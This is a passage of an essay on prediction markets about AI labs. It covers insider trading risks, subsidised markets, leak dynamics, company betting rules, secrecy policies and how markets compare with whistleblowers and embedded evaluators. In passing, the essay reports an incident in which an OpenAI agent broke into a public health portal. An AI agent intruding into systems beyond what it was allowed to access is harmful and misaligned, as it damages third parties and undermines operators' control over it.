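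### Subsidies, play money and better questions

The LessWrong post suggests subsidising important markets, which would let a sponsor choose which facts people can make money by trading on. A foundation could fund an automated market maker that uses Hanson's formula. The foundation's largest possible loss on a YES outcome would be b·ln(1/p0), where b is the liquidity parameter and p0 is the opening price. With b = 10,000 and an opening price of 10 cents, it would lose at most about $23,000.

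This would allow large bets on safety questions even when trading is thin, and the sponsor would cover winnings that otherwise come from uninformed traders. The essay on insider trading describes the danger that those traders might leave because they think the market is rigged, which Hanson is willing to accept. With a sponsor, the market could survive without them.

The subsidy would have to be much larger to tempt a careful insider. An employee who is 90% sure of a pause could expect to make about $17,600 from this market by moving the price from 10 to 90 cents. If the employee has a 5% chance of being caught and losing $2 million in pay and shares, the expected loss is $100,000. For the expected profit to match that loss, the foundation would have to risk about $131,000 on the market, and the employee would have to stake $125,000, which would make the bet conspicuous. A sponsor who openly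 aimed the money at employees would also be paying them to break their contracts.

Outsiders face no such risk. An expected gain of a few thousand dollars may justify spending several days analyzing published test results, company filings and job advertisements. A subsidy would therefore mostly pay for better analysis of public evidence. The LessWrong post raises the concern that markets could instead concentrate wealth in the labs, whose people have more information and better AI to trade with.

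Larger payouts also give traders more reason to influence the events they bet on, a danger Macey and Enriques consider more serious than insider trading. They call a contract "corruption-prone" if traders can influence the event that decides it. An engineer who stands to gain $100,000 from a containment failure has a reason to leave a safeguard switched off. In 2003 a plan for a market on Middle Eastern politics, funded by the American military research agency DARPA, collapsed within days of press coverage. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that people could bet on attacks or assassinations and perhaps profit from them.

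Macey and Enriques propose that exchanges refuse by default to list contracts on decisions that one person or a small group controls, unless safeguards such as independent verification or position limits remove the danger. This rule would probably cover a lab's decision to pause training. The terms of Kalshi's pause contract include a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per trader, a threshold above which an exchange can demand an explanation. But the terms also list the labs among the sources used to decide the outcome.

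In June 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed making the misuse of confidential information a ground for banning a contract. By August, according to CBS News, Kalshi had removed contracts on what people say at sports events at the commission's request, although they drew $90 million in trading a month. A small contract designed to draw secrets out of AI labs would have fewer defenders than those contracts had.

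Play money removes most of the reward for sabotage. Insiders still risk dismissal for breaking confidentiality, but several traded on the 2023 statement on AI risk anyway, for amusement or status. Play-money sites can also list questions that few people would bet real money on. In May 2025 the Manifold contract *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* stood at 12%. Its rules counted a pause of any length, so traders couldn't dispute whether a pause was long enough. But an employee with a serious warning gains almost nothing by betting play money on it, and officials may not take the resulting price seriously.

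Better wording could tie a contract more closely to the safety question, but a contract on Anthropic's Claude Mythos model shows how hard this is. According to Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos*, Polymarket opened the contract in March 2026, after *Fortune* reported on a data leak revealing that Anthropic feared the model might be too powerful to release immediately. The contract, which drew nearly $3 million in trading, covered Mythos or any model with all the characteristics described in the leak.

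In June Anthropic released Fable, a more limited relative of the model. Polymarket then added a rule that any model would count if its official name included "Mythos" or if Anthropic described it as "Mythos-class". Traders who had bet on other dates were furious. The original rules depended partly on what the model could do, but under the new one Anthropic's own label was enough. The safety concern had reached the public through the data leak and *Fortune* before the contract existed.

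A contract could also allow time between an event and its disclosure. For example, it could pay out if a lab confirms by next June that it paused training between July and September. Insiders could then bet on a pause that the lab planned to reveal later, though they would still have to guess whether the lab would follow through.

Random audits could go further. Suppose an exchange lists ten questions about a lab's internal tests, and a regulator picks one at random, checks the lab's records and publishes the answer. The exchange refunds all bets on the other nine. A trader's average gain falls to a tenth, but somebody who thinks the chance is 40% still breaks even at 40 cents, so prices still reflect traders' estimates. The regulator could answer all ten questions without a market, so the scheme would mainly be useful if inspectors had time to check only a few.

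### Prices compared with direct disclosure

Overseers can also learn about a lab from whistleblowers, from its system cards and incident reports, and from embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the lab with access to its models and records. The table shows what each source can typically offer.

| Source | Detail | Verifiability | Speed | Protection of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
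| Market price | A probability without a reason | Only the outcome, once it is public | Minutes, if an insider trades | A pseudonym at best, and trades may stay public forever |
| Whistleblower | High, sometimes with documents | Good if investigators can obtain the records | Days to months | Legal protection for some reports |
| System card | High, but the lab chooses what to include | Partial, if outsiders can repeat the tests | Usually at release | No individual source |
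| Incident report | The cause, the damage and the response | Partial, since victims may have their own records | Hours to months | No individual source |
| Embedded evaluator | Potentially the highest | Good for the evaluator, indirect for the public | Days, if free to report | Known to the lab, so dependent on guaranteed independence |

Even a disclosure written by the lab itself can give much more detail than a market price. OpenAI's statement of 7 August 2026 gave the reason for slowing Astra's release and also mentioned the model's progress in programming. A fall in the price of a release contract could have suggested the delay, but not the reason for it or the progress in programming. But OpenAI chose when to publish the statement and what to include, whereas it cannot approve or edit a market price.

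A market price could help the public most when a lab is slow to disclose an incident. OpenAI disclosed its September training pause within five days of the incident, which left little time for a leak to help. The June intrusion into the health portal left more time, and Albanese complained about the delay in disclosing it. But an insider could have warned the public through a price only if a suitable contract existed. A message to the portal's operators would have told them what to fix.

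California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act defines these incidents narrowly. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn much more than the public does.

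The same act forbids these developers from punishing employees whose job is to manage such risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it does not protect betting. An employee who reports a failed test can explain it, name the people who saw it and tell investigators where to find the results. If the employee bets on a delay first, the lab has a legitimate reason to dismiss them, and anyone who wants to discredit the warning can point to the profit.

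Embedded evaluators could provide detailed information quickly, but they depend on the lab for access and may have agreed to keep what they see confidential. A prediction market price can help outsiders check on them. If the price of a contract on a lab's next release falls sharply and its evaluators report nothing, a regulator has a reason to ask whether they have seen the latest tests. The regulator can ask this without knowing who sold the shares, and the evaluators can answer from the records.

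## What leaking prices cost the labs' security, and how labs respond

A regulator who sees a release contract fall from 70 to 40 cents may phone the lab to ask why. Competitors, investors and foreign intelligence services can see the same fall, and some could use it against the lab.

### Who could use a leak

A rival lab would mostly want the launch date. If its own model is nearly ready, it can announce first and take the headlines, or wait a week to avoid a direct comparison. The known cases would have given it a few days' notice, which is too little time to build a better model, so the lab whose date leaked loses some publicity and perhaps some early customers.

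Investors have more money at stake. CNA reports that bets on Anthropic's stock market listing influenced how small investors speculated on it. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* puts the company's value after the November 2026 listing at around $1.5 trillion, so a 1% fall in the shares would erase about $15 billion. A few thousand dollars can move the price of a thinly traded contract on a model's release. If shareholders come to treat such contracts as leaks, someone could bet against the shares and then push the contract's price down, which would hurt the lab even though the price contained no secret.

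An intelligence service would watch for a sudden jump in capability, especially in hacking. If the price of a leaderboard contract rose while the price of the release contract stayed the same, that might be a sign of such a jump, but it would reveal little about what the model can do. A service with no source inside a lab might use the price to decide which lab to target, but one that already has a source there would learn almost nothing from it.

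Criminals could benefit from learning of a security incident before the lab has fixed it. Suppose a flaw exposes customers' conversations and the repair takes two weeks. A bet on an outage or a delay might prompt an attacker to start looking for the flaw, even though the bet wouldn't describe it. If someone named the affected product in a comment under the contract, that would help the attacker far more.

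### Harms that outlast the secret

A leaked launch date loses its value on launch day, but the market can harm the lab in two more lasting ways. First, it gives employees a standing financial incentive to break confidence. An engineer who wanted to sell a launch date used to need a buyer who would pay and keep quiet. On Polymarket, the engineer can bet on the date at any hour against strangers who don't know the engineer has inside information. The National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks* lists product release dates among the information that employees may try to profit from this way.

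Betting on inside information could spread among colleagues, because an employee who believes that everyone else is doing it will probably find it easier to start. *Gamblers have made $8 million on Polymarket betting on military operations* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that an Israeli air force officer facing charges over such bets claimed that "The entire Israel Air Force is involved in gambling," though he had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

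The other lasting harm is that the trading record could lead a hostile intelligence service to an employee willing to sell information. The service could look for wallets that repeatedly win bets on one lab's launches. Unlike a prosecutor, it doesn't need proof, so it can approach ten people and be wrong about nine of them. An employee who has already broken the rules is also open to blackmail.

However, it is hard to find the person behind a wallet. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* traced the money behind suspicious wallets, but often only as far as a company that pools the funds of thousands of customers. A court can order the company to name the customer, but a foreign intelligence service would have to hack or bribe the company, or find some other clue, such as a reused username. Manifold users identified insiders more easily in 2023, when one trader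 recognised his former colleagues.

### Military contracts as a comparison

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in contracts on military action. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), a report by a collective of academics and investigators who trace corruption, examines all 435,672 Polymarket contracts that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defines a long-shot bet as one wallet spending at least $2,500 within an hour on shares at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of the 66,425 such bets, 14% won, compared with 52% of those on military and defence contracts, even though the prices implied at most a 35% chance of winning.

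The collective selected these bets without regard to whether they won, but the outcomes were not independent. Before the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, traders placed 19 long-shot bets on three contracts with successive deadlines. All 19 bets won because of that one strike, and eight wallets made a total of $1.8 million. If traders as a whole underestimated the likelihood of a few such attacks, the win rate could reach 52% without any insiders.

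To test for this, the collective looked at how wins were distributed among wallets. In contracts that depend on a small group's decision, such as a military strike or an interest rate, 18% of wallets won nearly all their long shots. In contracts that depend on the public, mostly elections, where few people can have inside information, 11% did. The difference is consistent with insider trading but is not large.

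In August 2026 the collective published a follow-up study in which it searched 12,355 wallets for the most likely insiders. It selected wallets that had bet in fewer than 100 markets, on at most two topics, and had won at least 75% of their long shots. It found 556 such wallets, which it called "Orcas", and 152 of them had bet on military contracts. According to Nieberg, those 152 staked $2 million on military long shots, won 97.2% of them and collected $8 million.

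Much of that 97.2% comes from the selection, because the screen requires wins. A wallet with three or fewer long shots can reach a 75% win rate only by winning all of them. Like Mitts and Ofir's screen, this one picks out lucky bettors along with insiders, and the collective accepts that some Orcas may have been lucky. The screen also misses insiders who trade differently. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, the soldier charged over the Maduro raid, is not among the 152 because he built up his position slowly.

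Other evidence depends less on how the Orcas were selected. More than half of them placed their first long-shot bet within two days of opening an account, according to the collective's press release, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. But a newcomer with no inside information might do the same during a heavily reported war.

A foreign army watching the bets live could not tell in advance which would win, so the 52% is the more relevant figure for it. If it had treated every large long-shot bet on a strike as a warning, it would have been right about half the time, which might be enough to justify moving aircraft for a night.

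Such bets become more visible when other traders copy them. An Orca bet on American action before the June 2025 strikes. Then, hours before the strikes, an automated account bet $200,000 on the same outcome and a high-volume trader bet $100,000. The collective found a similar sequence before the strikes of February 2026. Its co-founder David Szakonyi argues that copying spreads a leak "in a way that is impossible to contain".

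The order of the bets doesn't prove that the later traders were copying. Israel had already been bombing Iran, and large traders may have reacted to the same news. The two big bets also exceed the $164,292 that the April study found in long shots on the three winning contracts, so the traders probably placed them at prices above 35 cents or on other contracts. If the price had already risen, the bets may have added little to the warning.

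### Where the comparison fails

If a model launch leaks a few hours early, the lab loses some publicity, and a rival lab can respond only by moving its own launch date. A leak a few hours before an air strike is more serious because it can get people killed and give the adversary time to move its forces.

The long-shot test would also work badly on many release contracts. By the time an employee is sure of the date, public clues have often pushed the price far above 35 cents. The GPT-5.5 contract stood at 87% six days before the launch, so an employee who bought then would not have met the test. The $381 bet on D4vd in the Google case was too small to meet it.

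The collective's results suggest that AI contracts are less affected. Long shots won most often in culture, followed by politics at 25%, so they must have won less than 25% of the time in business and technology. But the study did not treat AI as a separate category, so contracts on model releases could stand out within technology, as military contracts do within politics.

In other ways, AI launches resemble military strikes. The collective rates the risk highest when a small group decides on behalf of an institution, because many people help to prepare and carry out the decision. A launch fits that description well. In both cases, a correct bet also earns more when the deadline is narrow. In a sample of 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen, shares cost an average of 10 cents in single-day contracts and 43 cents in contracts longer than a week. A winning $1,000 bet would have made $9,000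 at the first price and about $1,325 at the second. Polymarket's daily contracts on Gemini 3.0 offered the same kind of reward to anyone who knew the launch date.

### Company rules on betting

Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that few of the more than 100 companies, law firms, banks, public relations firms and hedge funds surveyed that March had explicit rules on prediction markets. OpenAI was an exception. It updated its policy shortly before it dismissed an employee for breaking it. The policy forbids staff to use non-public information in outside financial markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026).

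Google declined to comment to Semafor. Qazinform's *Google engineer accused of insider betting scheme* reports that after Michele Spagnuolo's arrest in May, a Google spokeswoman called betting on the company's confidential information "a serious breach of our policies". Journalists have written less about Anthropic's rules on prediction markets than about its rules on selling its own shares. After two early opportunities to sell, most Anthropic employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date of any sale at least 30 days in advance, and many of them 60 days.

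More companies adopted rules as the year went on, though the rules differ in what they forbid. The Standard's *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets, sources say* describes new restrictions at several banks, and iLounge's *Prediction Markets Covered by Insider Trading Policy of Apple* covers a change Apple made in October.

| Company | What employees may not do |
|---|---|
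| OpenAI and Google | Bet using confidential information |
| Apple | Bet using confidential information, including that of suppliers and customers |
| Seagate, a maker of data storage | Speculate on anything of which Seagate is the subject |
| Goldman Sachs | Bet on financial markets or political events where this could create a conflict of interest |
| Bank of America | Bet on certain contracts about companies, the economy or financial services |

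A ban on using confidential information is hard to enforce. An OpenAI employee could claim to have worked out a launch date from public code, as Rishab Jain does for Google's launches, and the company would have to show otherwise. Under Seagate's rule, which Bloomberg Law describes, placing the bet is itself a violation. An AI lab would do better to copy Seagate and also ban bets about rival labs, since researchers hear about one another's plans from friends and former colleagues. Employees who make these bets as a hobby would have to stop, and markets would lose some people who are good at interpreting public evidence.

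Even a strict rule works only if the lab can connect a bet to an employee. At least one entertainment company has set up a hotline for anonymous reports about colleagues who bet, according to HeadTopics' *Hollywood Quietly Banning Prediction Market Betting on Movie News, Release Dates*. Kalshi knows its customers' names and had about 200 internal investigations open in May 2026, though the few it had made public did not concern companies. A lab's rules also don't bind everyone who knows its secrets. Apple's policy covers contractors and the relatives an employee lives with, but a cloud provider's staff are subject to their own employer's rules.

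### The cost of telling fewer people

A lab can also reduce the number of people who know a secret. If n people know it and each independently bets on it with probability r, the chance that at least one bets is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The table assumes that r is one in a thousand.

| People who know | Chance that somebody bets |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 86% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 12 | 1% |

To get from 86% to 18% without telling fewer people, the lab would have to make each person ten times less likely to bet. Compartments, which limit each secret to the staff who need it, may therefore seem easier.

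But compartments slow research down. Two teams may spend a month on the same bug because neither can see the other's results. A researcher who can't see how a model was trained may misread its behaviour in a test. It is hard to estimate how much of this harm comes from guarding against market leaks, since labs also restrict access for other reasons, such as protecting their models from theft.

Restricting access may also weaken internal criticism. If 200 people can read a worrying safety result, some of them will probably have no stake in the launch and will ask why the lab is going ahead. A group of twelve may consist mostly of people working towards the launch date, and anyone in it who has doubts has few colleagues to consult.

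OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows that confidentiality rules can affect safety staff in particular. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company said they had violated its procedures for sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that they allegedly gave the information to an outside AI safety organisation. The case has no reported connection with betting, but a lab that tightened its rules after a betting scandal would also make it riskier for staff to talk to such organisations.

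A lab could limit who knows the launch date and keep test results open to its researchers. Traders can bet directly on the date, while a test result usually affects a contract only if it delays the launch. Most researchers can do their work without knowing the exact date.

Another approach is to limit what employees can trade instead of what they can know, as Anthropic's rule on shares does. Mint reports that the rule is partly meant to let executives discuss sensitive matters more openly with staff. A complete ban on trading AI contracts could serve the same purpose if employees obeyed it, but the share rule is much easier to enforce because the company knows who owns its shares.

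### Removing a market or refusing to comment

A lab that finds a contract about its secret may want the exchange to take it down, but the request could confirm the secret. In November 2026 the bookmaker BetOnline temporarily removed its bets on who would play the next James Bond, after large bets had made Callum Turner the favourite. HeadTopics quotes the bookmaker as saying it feared a credible leak. The removal and the explanation gave people who had missed the bets a reason to take them seriously.

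The size of this effect depends on how selective the lab is. Suppose that 10% of contracts about unannounced models are correct, and that the lab asks the exchange to remove half of the correct ones and 5% of the others. A removal then raises the probability that the contract is correct from 10% to 53%. If the lab objected to every contract about its unannounced models, a removal would reveal nothing, but the exchange would soon tire of the requests.

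When the organisers of the 2023 statement on AI risk asked for a Manifold contract to be deleted, its creator's reaction drew more attention to it. A Manifold moderator has described handling a request more quietly. Someone at a large technology company, on their boss's instructions, asked him to delete a contract about the company. He hid it from the site's listings and had the person cancel the bets, though even that could have looked suspicious to the traders involved.

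A lab can instead refuse to comment on any rumour, true or false. This is called a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used to raise a Soviet submarine. When asked for records about the ship, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny having any. The policy works only if the lab also stays silent when it has nothing to hide. Say 30% of launch rumours are true, and the lab denies 80% of the false ones and answers "no comment" to all other rumours. The rumours that get a "no comment" are then true 68% of the time. If the lab answers "no comment" to every rumour, the figure stays at 30%.

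A lab that follows this rule can't correct a false rumour that is hurting it. Executives have to follow the rule too, and Sam Altman's public salute on the eve of GPT-5.5 shows how easily one of them can break it. The same reasoning applies to employees who bet for fun. If a researcher who regularly trades AI contracts suddenly stops, colleagues may guess that the researcher has learned something. A permanent ban on such bets removes that clue.

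### Announcing sooner and hiding prices

A lab can also reduce the risk of a leak by keeping the secret for less time. If there is a 1% chance each day that an insider bets on it, the chance is 26% over 30 days but 5% over five days. A lab that announces its launch date a month ahead leaves insiders little to bet on, apart from any later change of plan. But it also tells rivals the date, and will be embarrassed if it misses the date. Early disclosure suits a training pause better, because the pause has already happened and a rival can do little with the news.

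Announcing an unfixed security flaw early could be worse than a leak. The lab might warn affected companies privately and publish once they have repaired their systems, but each company it warns adds more people who could bet on the information.

Robin Hanson discussed a different solution for markets on terrorism, hiding the prices for a time. Officials could use the forecast at once, and terrorists would see it only when it was out of date. Hiding prices completely is difficult, though, because traders have to know what a share costs before they buy it. An exchange could admit only approved traders, but it would then lose most of the public whose knowledge it is meant to collect. Polymarket would also have to stop settling its trades on a public blockchain.

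Hiding who traded while leaving the price visible would be easier. Copy traders could no longer follow a particular wallet, and foreign intelligence services would lose their list of possible recruits. Kalshi's public feed already works this way. But outside researchers would lose the evidence they use to find insiders. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective calls open records Polymarket's "redeeming feature", even though it considers them a security risk.

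The collective recommends that Polymarket check every trader's identity and concludes that only a ban on the riskiest contracts would be enough. A ban is reasonable for contracts on air strikes, where a leak can kill people, but harder to justify for contracts on launch dates. A contract on whether a lab has an unfixed security flaw would be a better candidate.

### Which secrets deserve protection

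A lab has good reason to hide an unrepaired flaw, the details of a dangerous capability or the way it protects its models, because an attacker could use them. It also has some claim to keep a new model secret until the planned announcement. Journalists who receive the model a week early can test it properly before they write about it, and the public loses little by waiting. The organisers of the 2023 statement made a similar argument. The case for secrecy is much weaker when a lab conceals a failed safety test to avoid embarrassment and releases the model anyway, since its users then bear a risk they don't know about.

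Many incidents fall into more than one of these groups. When an OpenAI agent broke into a public health portal in June 2026, the portal's operators needed to know immediately, but the public could reasonably have waited until the operators had fixed the vulnerability. After that, silence would mainly have protected OpenAI's reputation. If a lab can't name the event that will end the secrecy, such as a completed fix, it may be hiding the incident for its own benefit.

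A price can show at most that something has gone wrong, not how to exploit it, so the most dangerous details are the hardest to leak this way. But an insider who bets has no reason to care whether a secret protects users or executives. A lab can therefore justify a ban on betting even when it can't justify the secret. An employee who learns of a hidden test failure can still report it to the authorities.

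Labs are poor judges of what they should keep secret, because people can easily mistake a fact that embarrasses them for a sensitive one. To address this, a lab could notify a regulator at once and agree on a publication date, which it could postpone only by showing that the danger remained. The regulator's staff would then know the secret too, so they would also need to be banned from betting.
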